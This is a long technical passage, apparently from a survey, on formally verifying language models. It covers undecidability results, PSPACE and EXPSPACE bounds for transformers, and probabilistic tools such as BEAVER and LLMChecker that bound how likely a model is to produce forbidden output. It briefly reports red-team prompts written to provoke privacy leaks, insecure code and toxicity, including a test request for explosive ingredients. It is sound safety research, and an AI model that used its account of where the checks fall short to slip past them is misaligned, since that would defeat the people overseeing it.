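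An invariant is useful if a person or a program can complete its three checks, as with "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" for Bradley's three-line program. No algorithm finds a useful invariant in every case where the property is true, and in some of those cases none exists. For any sound proof system a verifier uses, some transformer never writes HALT, but the system contains no proof of this. If such a proof always existed, running the model while searching through all proofs would again solve the halting problem.

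### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result from halting to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others do not, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

The theorem is about all programs together, not any particular one. For a single model and prompt, the model either writes HALT at some point or never does, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, although we may not know which. A question can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases. In the result of Qiu and colleagues, those cases are the prompts.

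Many of these cases are easy. In a typical transformer, a token's score is the inner product of a fixed vector for that token with the network's final hidden vector. Suppose the vector for a forbidden token lies exactly halfway between the vectors for two other tokens. Its score is then always the average of their scores, so it can never be higher than both. Greedy decoding will never choose it, provided ties go to another token. This proof holds for every prompt and every length, regardless of what the rest of the network computes.

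Rice's theorem also does not apply to properties of a program's structure, such as whether a generation program always removes a certain token before choosing the next one. A person can often check this by reading the code.

The simulating transformers also differ from trained models because theorists choose their weights by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their construction does not imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. There is some evidence, however, that transformers can learn to follow algorithms. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers, with inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, models given numbers in unary notation, where five is written as five identical letters, scored at least 99.7%. Models given binary numbers scored 100% with relative positional encodings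 and essentially zero without them.

Brösamle and Eckstein trained transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by a standard search algorithm. The models periodically summarized their progress and continued from the summary alone. One model, trained on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which each took between one and nine million tokens.

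Trained transformers can follow an algorithm for a very long time, but the ones in these experiments learned a single algorithm from examples of its steps, and they made mistakes. The halting argument needs a simulation that stays correct however long it runs, and neither experiment shows that a model trained on ordinary text can do this. Hand-set weights still matter when verifying models from unknown sources, because an attacker could choose the weights.

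### Two arguments about AI alignment

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI safety. It assumes that human values are encoded in a judge, a program that approves or rejects any output given its input. It then shows that no verifier can decide for every AI model whether the judge would approve all of that model's outputs. The proof resembles Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, because a model could run the verifier on its own code and produce an output the judge rejects exactly when the verifier certifies the model.

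They accept that provably aligned systems can be built by starting from components proven to be aligned and combining them in ways that preserve alignment. They also describe a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with one approved in advance. Because the filter needs the model to finish, they propose limiting the number of steps. They point out that limiting each response from a language model is not enough if an agent program calls the model in a loop, because the loop may never end.

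They go further than the theorem when they argue that alignment should be guaranteed by a model's architecture and not imposed afterwards on an arbitrary model. The lack of a method that works for all models does not rule out a proof for a particular trained model. Their own filter can also be added to any finished model that always halts.

They also claim that if a model always halts, its alignment becomes decidable. This is true in their main example, where every input is L bits long and a verifier could in principle try all 2^L of them, but it is false if inputs can have any length. For example, a program could take a number n, run a Turing machine M for n steps, and give a forbidden output if M has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether any input leads to the forbidden output means deciding whether M ever halts.

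Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) goes further in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly capable general AI in a way that is infallible, complete and computationally tractable at once. Verifiers that are sound but incomplete would still be possible, and practical tools are usually of this kind. RnnVerify, for example, left about a third of its queries unresolved but was still useful for the rest.

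Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite their own code, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep a certificate, and that engineering cannot achieve verifiably safe general AI. The theorem does not support this conclusion, because a system could rewrite everything except a filter on its outputs and keep a certificate that depends only on the filter. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such containment sacrifices generality, but the system could still change its behaviour in any way the filter allows.

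Gumbau Mezquita also rejects the suggestion, which the paper attributes to Melo and colleagues, that restricting AI to finite systems that always halt would solve the problem. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, however large. But Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a safety property is decidable for one fixed finite structure, where the obstacle is the amount of computation. A deployed model is such a structure because its context and precision are bounded.

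## The case that deployed models are finite and the obstacle is cost

The undecidability results assume a context that can grow without limit, and most of the constructions also need more precise numbers as the context grows. A deployed model has a fixed context window (the largest number of tokens it can read at once) and stores each number in a fixed number of bits.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often confuse a single fixed system of this kind with a family of ever larger models, one for each input length. Many proofs that transformers are Turing-complete (able to compute whatever a Turing machine can) are about such a family. For a single fixed system, an algorithm can in principle answer every question the previous section raised, but the obstacle is how long it takes.

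### Counting the contexts

In the Markov chain of Spieker and colleagues, every prefix was a separate state, so the chain had no end without a length cap. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, use only the context that the model can read as the state. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, there are

T + T² + … + T^K

possible contexts. Each step adds one token until the window is full. After that, each step adds a token at the end and deletes the oldest one, so the chain moves among the T^K full contexts.

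One toy example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts of one to three tokens. A small transformer trained on a sequence of 40 digits gives next-token probabilities for every context, and these fill a 14 × 14 table of the chances of moving from one context to another. Questions about the model's output at any length can then be answered by ordinary calculation from the table.

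Under greedy decoding, each context has only one successor. If generation runs for more steps than there are contexts, some context must occur twice, and from then on the model repeats the same stretch of text forever. A verifier can therefore find out whether the model ever writes HALT by running it until a context repeats.

Softmax sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so any full context can lead to any other within K steps. If generation never stops, then with probability one the model will eventually write every possible string of K tokens, including those that contain the password.

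A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 8,192 give about 10^40,960 contexts. Zekri and colleagues calculate that the table for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would have about 10^9,632 nonzero entries. No computer could list all of those contexts or entries. By comparison, GPT-3's training data contained about 5 × 10^11 tokens.

The difficulty of verification depends on what happens when the context window fills up. If generation stops there, a greedy response to one prompt takes at most 8,192 steps, and running the model once is enough to check it. The difficulty is then the number of possible prompts. If the program deletes the oldest tokens and continues, verification can be hard even for one prompt.

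### What a model with a sliding window can compute

In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) study transformers with a constant number of parameters, constant precision, and a context window whose length s(n) depends on the input length n. They show that if s(n) is at least n and the model can generate any number of tokens, these transformers solve exactly the decision problems that a Turing machine can solve with a number of tape cells proportional to s(n).

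One direction of the proof is simple. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the latest s(n) tokens, computing the next one and reusing the same scratch space for each token.

The other direction uses a Post machine, which has a finite list of states and a queue of symbols. At each step it removes the symbol at the front and adds a new one at the back. It can simulate a Turing machine by cycling the tape's contents through the queue. A sliding window works the same way, since the oldest token drops out whenever a new one comes in. In Li and Wang's transformer, an attention head fetches the symbol from the oldest token, the newest token holds the machine's state, and a feed-forward layer looks up the rule. The construction needs only one layer with one head, but it uses hard attention.

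A binary counter shows how long such a model can run. Suppose that each token is #, 0 or 1 together with a carry of 0 or 1, and that there is also a token HALT. The next token depends on the oldest token in the window and the carry in the newest one:

- If the oldest token is a digit, add the carry to it, write the resulting digit and pass on any new carry.
- If the oldest token is # and the carry is 0, write # with a carry of 1.
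- If the oldest token is # and the carry is 1, write HALT.

With a window of four tokens and the prompt #000, where every carry is 0, the model writes #100, #010, #110, #001 and so on, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in binary with the lowest digit first. After 7 the counter overflows to 000 and the model writes HALT, having written 32 tokens before it. With a window of s tokens, HALT comes after s × 2^(s−1) tokens. For a window of 100, that is about 6 × 10³¹.

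Li and Wang's first construction can need about s(n) tokens per step of the Turing machine. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), they reduced this to about s(n)^(6k/K), where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of attention heads in all layers. With two tapes and 6,000 heads, the exponent is 1/500, so the slowdown is negligible for any realistic window.

### How hard one prompt can be

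Li and Wang's theorem lets us work out how hard it is to decide whether greedy generation with a sliding window ever produces HALT from a given prompt. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the input gives the window length s in unary, as s marks instead of digits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input, and a PSPACE-complete problem is one in PSPACE that is at least as hard as every other problem there.

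Deciding whether the model ever outputs HALT is in PSPACE because a verifier only has to store the current context and a count of the steps. If the count exceeds the number of possible contexts and HALT has not appeared, the model is repeating itself and will never output HALT. The count may reach 10^40,960, but storing it takes only 40,961 digits.

Deciding whether a transformer will write HALT is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because Li and Wang's construction turns a Turing machine that uses a polynomial number of cells into a transformer with a window of polynomial length. The transformer takes the machine's input as its prompt and writes HALT if the machine accepts, so any algorithm that decides whether the transformer writes HALT also solves the original problem. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every problem in PSPACE.

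Deciding whether any prompt that fits in the window leads to HALT is still in PSPACE, because a verifier can test the prompts one at a time and reuse the same memory.

The result also limits what invariants can do. If every model that never writes HALT had an invariant proving it, and each invariant were short enough to check in polynomial time, an algorithm could guess the invariant and check it. That would place all of PSPACE in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and few complexity theorists believe the two classes are equal. For a finite model, a verifier with enough time can find an invariant for any true safety property, but for some models every such invariant is probably too large or too complicated to use.

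PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and practical cases may be much easier. Li and Wang's examples of PSPACE-complete problems include model checking, which engineers use on real hardware designs. Nobody has shown whether verifying trained transformers is as manageable.

### Searching all inputs to a single pass

Several papers study a simpler setting, in which a transformer reads a whole input once and accepts or rejects it, and the problem is to decide whether it accepts any input at all. These results don't address the generation loop, because the transformer's output never becomes part of its input. But checking consecution under greedy decoding is a problem of this kind, because it requires searching contexts of every length for one that breaks the invariant.

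In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that this question is undecidable for a general class of encoders with hard attention. Encoders read an entire input and return one result. The proof uses a tiling problem, in which rules specify which tiles may be adjacent. The input lists the tiles of a triangular pattern row by row. Attention heads look up each tile's neighbours, and the encoder accepts if every pair obeys the rules. No algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether a valid pattern of some size exists. The question about encoders remains undecidable even if the precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

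Fixed precision makes the question decidable. Sälzer and colleagues consider encoders whose positional encodings repeat after a fixed number of positions. They prove that if such an encoder accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in a measure of the encoder's size. With rounded numbers, the encoder can distinguish only a limited number of cases, so any longer input contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the result. An algorithm can guess an input up to this length and run the encoder on it, so the problem is in NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

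In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) examined unique-hard-attention transformers, in which each head copies from exactly one position and a fixed rule breaks ties by choosing the first or last. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. This holds for fixed precision as long as the arithmetic is always done in the same order. It has been proved, not just conjectured, that EXPSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

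| Type of transformer | Input length | Does it accept any input? |
|---|---|---|
| General encoders with hard attention | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| General encoders with hard attention | At most n, with n in unary | NP-complete |
| General encoders with hard attention | At most n, with n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-precision encoders, periodic positional encodings | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
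| Fixed-precision encoders, any positional encodings | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique-hard-attention transformers | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

### A small network with an enormous shortest input

The EXPSPACE result depends on a small transformer that accepts only extremely long inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues start with an input made of numbered cells, such as 0000a#0001b#0010c#, that continues up to 1111. At each #, an attention head attends to the previous #, and the network checks that the number has increased by one. With N digits instead of four, a network of size polynomial in N can check a row of 2^N cells.

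The input can then contain many such rows, with the cells in each numbered from zero. To compare a cell with the one in the same column of the previous row, a head attends to the most recent earlier cell with the same number. The network can then check that every row follows from the one before it by a fixed rule.

Suppose each row is a binary number with 2^N digits, one per cell, and each row must be one more than the row before it. If the network accepts only a complete count from all zeros to all ones, the input must have 2^(2^N) rows. For N = 8, that is more than 10^77. The rows can also record the successive tapes of any Turing machine that uses 2^N cells, so the problem is at least as hard as every problem in EXPSPACE.

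The same construction shows that transformers can describe some sets of inputs far more compactly than finite automata or recurrent networks can. If a finite automaton accepts anything, it accepts an input with fewer symbols than the automaton has states, so an automaton equivalent to this transformer needs more than 2^(2^N) states. A fixed-precision recurrent network with b bits of memory is an automaton with at most 2^b states, so it needs at least 2^N bits, which is over a trillion at N = 40. Converting a transformer into a recurrent network and then applying a method like RnnVerify can therefore fail because the recurrent network is too large. The same bound applies to state space models, which also have fixed-size memories.

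Real models may be easier to check than this result suggests. The counter works because an attention head can find the most recent matching cell. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXPTIME if ties always go to the earliest match instead. They leave open how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers can describe sets of inputs.

Work on a simple programming language called C-RASP gives a partial answer. A C-RASP program reads a string from left to right, counts earlier positions that meet certain conditions and compares the counts. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one string. In a restricted version, C-RASP+, programs can only count up to fixed thresholds. But if a C-RASP+ program accepts at least one string, it accepts one of at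 most exponential length.

C-RASP+ programs and fixed-precision transformers recognise the same sets of strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) improves the bound by writing strings in compressed form, so that a million copies of the letter a take only a few symbols. Any C-RASP+ program that accepts at least one string accepts one whose compressed form has polynomial length. Deciding whether a program accepts any string is therefore in NP, far below EXPSPACE. However, the bound depends on the size of the program, which could be much larger than the transformer it describes.

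### What model checkers can verify today

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. The verifier translates programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and passes them to Kind 2, an existing model checker that can prove properties for inputs of any length.

One of their examples recognises correctly nested brackets, such as [[][]]. The program counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts if the counts are equal at the end and closing brackets never outnumbered opening ones. In Lustre, each count becomes a variable that the program updates as it reads each symbol. The number of variables stays fixed, as in a recurrent network, so the program suits inductive proof.

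The verifier can check whether a program accepts any string, whether two programs accept the same strings, and whether one accepts only strings that the other accepts. Jiang, Hague and their co-authors tested it on 18 sets of strings. In one experiment, a search looked for a smaller version of a given program, and Kind 2 checked whether the two were equivalent. If they were not, Kind 2 supplied a string on which they differed, and the search continued. The search succeeded within the 300-second limit for 15 of the 18 sets. The checks took a total of 10 to 91 seconds per set, or roughly two to four seconds per round.

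In another experiment, the search had to find a program that fitted a list of labelled examples and accepted only strings allowed by a specification. The search succeeded for 11 of the 18 sets. The failures included the set of correctly nested brackets.

These proofs cover strings of any length, which the tools for trained transformers in the earlier sections cannot do. But the programs came from people or the search procedure, not from a trained network, and there is no known way to extract a C-RASP program from the weights of an ordinary transformer. The verifier also checks programs that read a string once, and the paper leaves chain of thought to future work.

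### Agents with external memory

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a file system. If the agent can store any amount of text, the context window no longer limits its memory.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. The paper then defines an agent with two transformers and an external memory. One transformer decides what to do next and the other carries it out, while simple tools fetch the relevant text from memory and write back the result. For any Turing machine, some agent of this kind simulates it on inputs of any length, one step per cycle, using transformers with finite precision that does not depend on the input. The halting argument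 therefore applies again, and no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever write HALT.

They also tested three open models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Each model either answered in a single response or worked as an agent that did one operation at a time. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate. But the agent version of GLM-4.5-Air still got about 17% of all the expressions wrong, so these agents were far from the exact simulation that the proof assumes.

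Cui and colleagues show that a system's computing power depends on how it handles text that does not fit in the context window. A program can replace earlier text with a summary, which keeps the memory at a constant size. It can also treat a long text as a queue, where the model reads the first part, adds a token to the end and moves forward by one. The memory is then proportional to the length of the prompt. If the model can call a tool that runs arbitrary Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of what the transformer does.

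| When the text exceeds the window | Available memory | Does greedy generation from one prompt ever write HALT? |
|---|---|---|
| Generation stops | One window | Run the model once |
| The program deletes the oldest token | One window | Decidable, PSPACE-complete for a window length in unary |
| The program summarises earlier text | Constant | Decidable |
| The program treats the text as a queue | Proportional to the prompt | Decidable |
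| The model uses unlimited external memory | Unlimited | Undecidable |

An agent's storage is finite too. In Qiao and colleagues' construction, the memory needed can grow in proportion to the running time, so a long enough computation could fill any disk. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 × 10¹² bits, so it has about 10^(2.4 trillion) possible states. An agent confined to that disk is still a finite system, so the halting theorem does not rule out a verifier for it.

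This reply is correct but has little practical value. Every ordinary computer is also finite, yet engineers verify software by finding an invariant that is short enough to check and holds for any amount of storage, rather than by listing the states of the disk. An agent that can rent more storage while it runs also has no fixed storage limit that a verifier could use in advance.

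## The case for bounding the probability of bad outputs

Under softmax sampling, a forbidden output can almost always occur, so it is more useful to bound its probability than to ask whether it is possible. Checking every possible output takes too much computation, but most are extremely unlikely, so a verifier can examine the likely ones and count the rest as unknown. This gives an interval, such as a probability between 2% and 9% that a given prompt leads to a forbidden output. The interval is sound if the true probability is certain to lie inside it.

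Wadhwa and colleagues argue that outside filters can't replace a bound on the probability of bad outputs when a model's weights are downloadable, because anyone who has the weights can remove the filters. They say developers of such models need to know how the model itself behaves before releasing it.

### How BEAVER computes the interval

BEAVER takes a model, a prompt and an oracle, which is a program that accepts or rejects a complete response. An earlier version handled only safety properties, but the current one works with any deterministic oracle.

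BEAVER builds a tree of prefixes. The root is the empty prefix, and each child adds one token to its parent. The probability of a prefix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The leaves of the tree are called the frontier, and a leaf is open until BEAVER has resolved it. BEAVER repeats two steps:

1. Pick the open leaf with the highest probability.
2. If it is a complete response, run the oracle on it. Otherwise, run the model once on that prefix and add a child for every token in the vocabulary.

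The probabilities of a prefix's children add up to the prefix's own probability, so the probabilities of all the leaves always add up to 1. The total probability of the rejected responses is a lower bound on the probability of a violation. For the upper bound, BEAVER adds the total probability of the open leaves, counting them all as violations. The gap between the bounds is therefore the total probability of the open leaves, and the interval contains the true probability of a violation no matter when BEAVER stops.

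For example, suppose a model has three tokens, a, b and END, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 at every step. Generation stops at END or after three letters, and the rule forbids two b's in a row. To keep the table short, the oracle rejects a response as soon as bb appears, because no later token can undo the violation.

| Pass | Prefix expanded | Its probability | Accepted so far | Rejected so far | Still open | Bounds on a violation |
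|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 to 0.70 |
| 2 | a | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 to 0.55 |
| 3 | aa | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 |
| 4 | b | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| 5 | ab | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| 6 | ba | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 exactly |

In the fourth pass, the prefix b splits into ba (0.10), bb (0.04) and a response that ends after b (0.06). The oracle rejects bb and accepts the finished response, while ba stays open. We can't tell until the sixth pass whether violations are more than 10% likely.

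Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no order of expansion is more efficient than BEAVER's for resolving every prefix whose probability is above a chosen tolerance. A prefix is at least as likely as any of its continuations, so BEAVER reaches all the prefixes above the tolerance before it expands any below it. Every other verifier of this kind also has to expand all the prefixes above the tolerance.

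With a real vocabulary, adding a child for every token would use too much memory. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step and adds the probability of the discarded ones to the upper bound, so the interval stays sound.

### What BEAVER could decide

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. A response counted as a violation in the privacy task if it contained an email address from a leaked corporate archive, and in the code task if pattern-matching rules found insecure C or C++ code. In the toxicity task, a classifier called Detoxify scored the text. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with system prompts written to provoke violations. Responses could have up to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

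BEAVER labelled a prompt risky if it proved that violations were more than 10% likely, and safe if it proved that they were at most 10% likely. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and undecided prompts:

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
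| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, 6% of the privacy prompts, 46% of the code prompts and 21% of the toxicity prompts stayed undecided. Privacy prompts took 3.5 seconds each on average, and prompts in the other tasks took about two minutes each.

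The paper compares BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. This method is also sound, but a repeated response adds no information. BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky in the toxicity task and 1.2 times as many in the code task. In the privacy task, the two verifiers reached almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

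Proving that a prompt is risky is easier than proving that it is safe. To prove a prompt risky, BEAVER needs to find bad responses with a total probability above 10%, but to prove it safe, BEAVER needs to find good responses with a total of at least 90%. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and each wording may be too unlikely for BEAVER to reach.

The 10% threshold is also very lenient, since a prompt labelled safe could still produce a violation in one response out of ten. A much stricter threshold would be hard to meet, because the discarded tokens and prefixes alone added about 2% to the upper bound on average in the code and toxicity tasks.

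The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the oracle and of the computed probabilities. If Detoxify misjudges a response, that response is counted wrongly in the interval. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a test with identical settings, small numerical differences between runs of the same model changed the verdict on three to six of 300 prompts.

### Giving the tree to a model checker

A group at the Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo turns a similar tree into a Markov chain and passes it to an existing probabilistic model checker. Users can then write the properties they want to check in PCTL, a temporal logic that can express statements such as "the probability of eventually reaching a biased text is below 1%".

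*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMChecker. At each step, LLMChecker keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has kept k of them, and it assigns the remaining probability to a single terminal state. In one test, Mistral-7B continued the phrase "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The resulting Markov chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability that the text would lean toward male terms was 3.65%.

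That figure is exact for the reduced chain but only a lower bound for the model. With α = 0.8, each step can discard 20% of the probability, or more if the limit of 15 tokens applies first. After five steps, the chain may cover only about 33% (0.8⁵) of what the model would write. A result of zero would therefore not show that the model never produces biased text.

In their September 2026 pipeline, Spieker and colleagues account for the missing part. Their extractor discards tokens with a probability below 0.5%, drops paths whose total probability falls below 0.01%, and stops after 20 tokens. They prove that if a property can hold only for completed outputs, then

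P(chain) ≤ P(model) ≤ P(chain) + P(discarded),

where the first two terms are the probabilities of the property in the chain and in the model. The lower bound holds because every path in the chain is a real path of the model with its original probability. The upper bound assumes that all the discarded paths would have satisfied the property.

They applied this to the small manufacturing model described earlier, a GPT-2 network with four layers and 53 tokens. They built 37,554 chains, one for each test input to each of eight differently trained versions, and checked them with the program PRISM. For the version trained on 70% of the data, the probability of a valid plan was at least 97.4% on average. Keeping tokens with probabilities as low as 0.01% reduced the discarded probability only from 2.5% to 1.9%, because the model spreads the rest over many very unlikely alternatives.

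For the versions trained on at least 10% of the data, no path in any chain put the manufacturing operations in the wrong order. Spieker and colleagues point out that this does not rule out such errors, because the discarded part could contain them. For the version trained on 10% of the data, that part averaged 15.5%.

The second model, which has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, writes molecules in a text notation called SMILES. The average chain had 13,150 states and took about eight minutes to extract. RDKit, an external chemistry program, checked whether each finished string described a possible molecule. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, complete strings made up 24.8% of the probability on average, and valid molecules 8.4%, so about two thirds of the completed output was invalid. Because these chains left out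 the remaining three quarters of the probability, the theorem implies that the average probability of a valid molecule could be anywhere from 8.4% to about 84%.

### Sound bounds and statistical bounds

Sampling can give much tighter upper bounds if we accept a small chance of error. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. It takes the number of harmful responses among n independent samples and returns lower and upper bounds on the probability of a harmful response. The experiments use a 95% confidence level, so the interval misses the true probability at most 5% of the time.

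If none of the n responses is harmful, the upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Twelve harmless responses give an upper bound of 26%, and 10,000 give 0.037%. The number of samples needed does not depend on response length, so sampling also works for long texts, where BEAVER would leave almost all of the probability unresolved. But sampling rarely finds very unlikely violations, and when it finds none, its lower bound is zero.

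The paper's sound bound is a separate lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful responses and add up their exact probabilities. To guide the search, they compare the network's internal activations on harmful and harmless example responses, and favour likely prefixes whose activations resemble the harmful ones. If this guidance is poor, the search finds less of the harmful probability, but the bound remains sound.

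In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and searched responses of up to 128 tokens for three forbidden chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1, sampling found no violation and gave an interval from 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The search proved that this probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one response in 2.5 million.

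This method gives no sound upper bound, so it can never show that a prompt is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented it and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B. It proved 20 of the prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 47 risky.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) computes a similar one-sided bound on the probability that a model reproduces a passage of its training text almost word for word. After each added token, the search keeps only a fixed number of the most likely continuations.

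A third option is to estimate the probability without guaranteeing a bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a version of the model altered to produce harmful text more often, then reweights the results to match the original model. This method can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, the chance of getting at least one such response in 500 attempts would be about 5%.

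Sound and statistical bounds can also be combined. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger collection and applied the Clopper–Pearson method to the number that BEAVER had proved risky. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the privacy prompts in the collection were risky.

### Why this is unrolling and not induction

BEAVER and the Simula tools examine the generation loop one step at a time, as bounded model checking does. They give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, but they have no step that covers all later tokens at once.

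The number of forward passes needed depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. If a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 32 steps, checking every response would take about 4.3 billion forward passes. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop after 1,023 passes, but if no response had broken the rule by then, the interval would still run from 0 to 1.

In the experiments, verification also took fewer passes when sampling was more restricted. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, verifying the full distribution at temperature 1 took an average of 1,134 passes and left 144 prompts undecided. With temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, it took 305 passes and left nine undecided. Greedy decoding took 27 and left none undecided. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth multiplied the number of passes by five to seven.

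Longer responses also take more computation to verify. In the three-token example, an exact answer takes six passes with a cap of three letters and 231 with a cap of ten. An answer for one cap doesn't apply to a longer one, because the probability of a violation is 6% with a cap of three letters, 7.4% with four and 10% with no cap.

BEAVER can also run without a length cap, and its interval then covers responses of every length. But the responses it has not reached count as open, so the interval would be nearly useless for a model that writes long texts.

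### An inductive certificate for a probability

Induction can bound a probability with a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value after the next step is never higher than its current value. To use one here, a verifier needs a function V that assigns a number to every prefix and satisfies three conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 once the output has broken the rule.
3. From any other prefix, the average of V over the next token is at most the current V.

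The probability of ever breaking the rule is then at most the value of V for the empty prefix, because the average of V over all runs can't rise above this starting value and V is at least 1 on every run that breaks the rule.

The three-token example has such a certificate. Let V be 0.1 if the prefix is empty or ends in a, 0.25 if it ends in a single b, 1 after bb, and 0 after END without a violation. Two calculations check the third condition for prefixes of every length:

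- Empty or ending in a: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.1
- Ending in a single b: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.25

The probability of a violation is therefore at most 10%, even with no cap on length.

A perfect certificate always exists in principle. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), a paper about random processes in general, relies on the fact that the probability of certain outcomes does not change on average when it is recalculated after each step. The exact probability of a violation from each prefix could therefore serve as V, but computing it is the original problem. Similarly, the set of reachable states is always an invariant but rarely a useful one.

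Nobody appears to have built a supermartingale certificate for a trained language model. The example is easy because its probabilities never change and V depends only on how the prefix ends. A transformer's next-token probabilities depend on the whole context, so a verifier would have to bound the average of V over contexts of every length. A useful certificate would also have to show that generation is likely to end before a violation occurs, since softmax sampling would eventually produce any forbidden string if it ran forever.

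The closest attempts borrow from control theory, which uses similar functions to keep machines within safe limits. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a penalty that grows without limit as a toxicity score approaches a chosen margin. They prove that adjusting the first token's internal vector can keep the score outside that margin. However, their proof treats the network's depth as time, so it covers changes from layer to layer, not from token to token. It applies to an idealised transformer with continuous depth, and they state that it does not model sampling or the behaviour of deployed models.

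*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) works token by token. It trains a classifier to recognise unsafe internal states and shifts the model's state whenever the state crosses the learned boundary. This substantially reduced the success of ten kinds of attack on four families of models. But the guarantee depends on the classifier having learned the right boundary, and sampling can still select any token after the shift.

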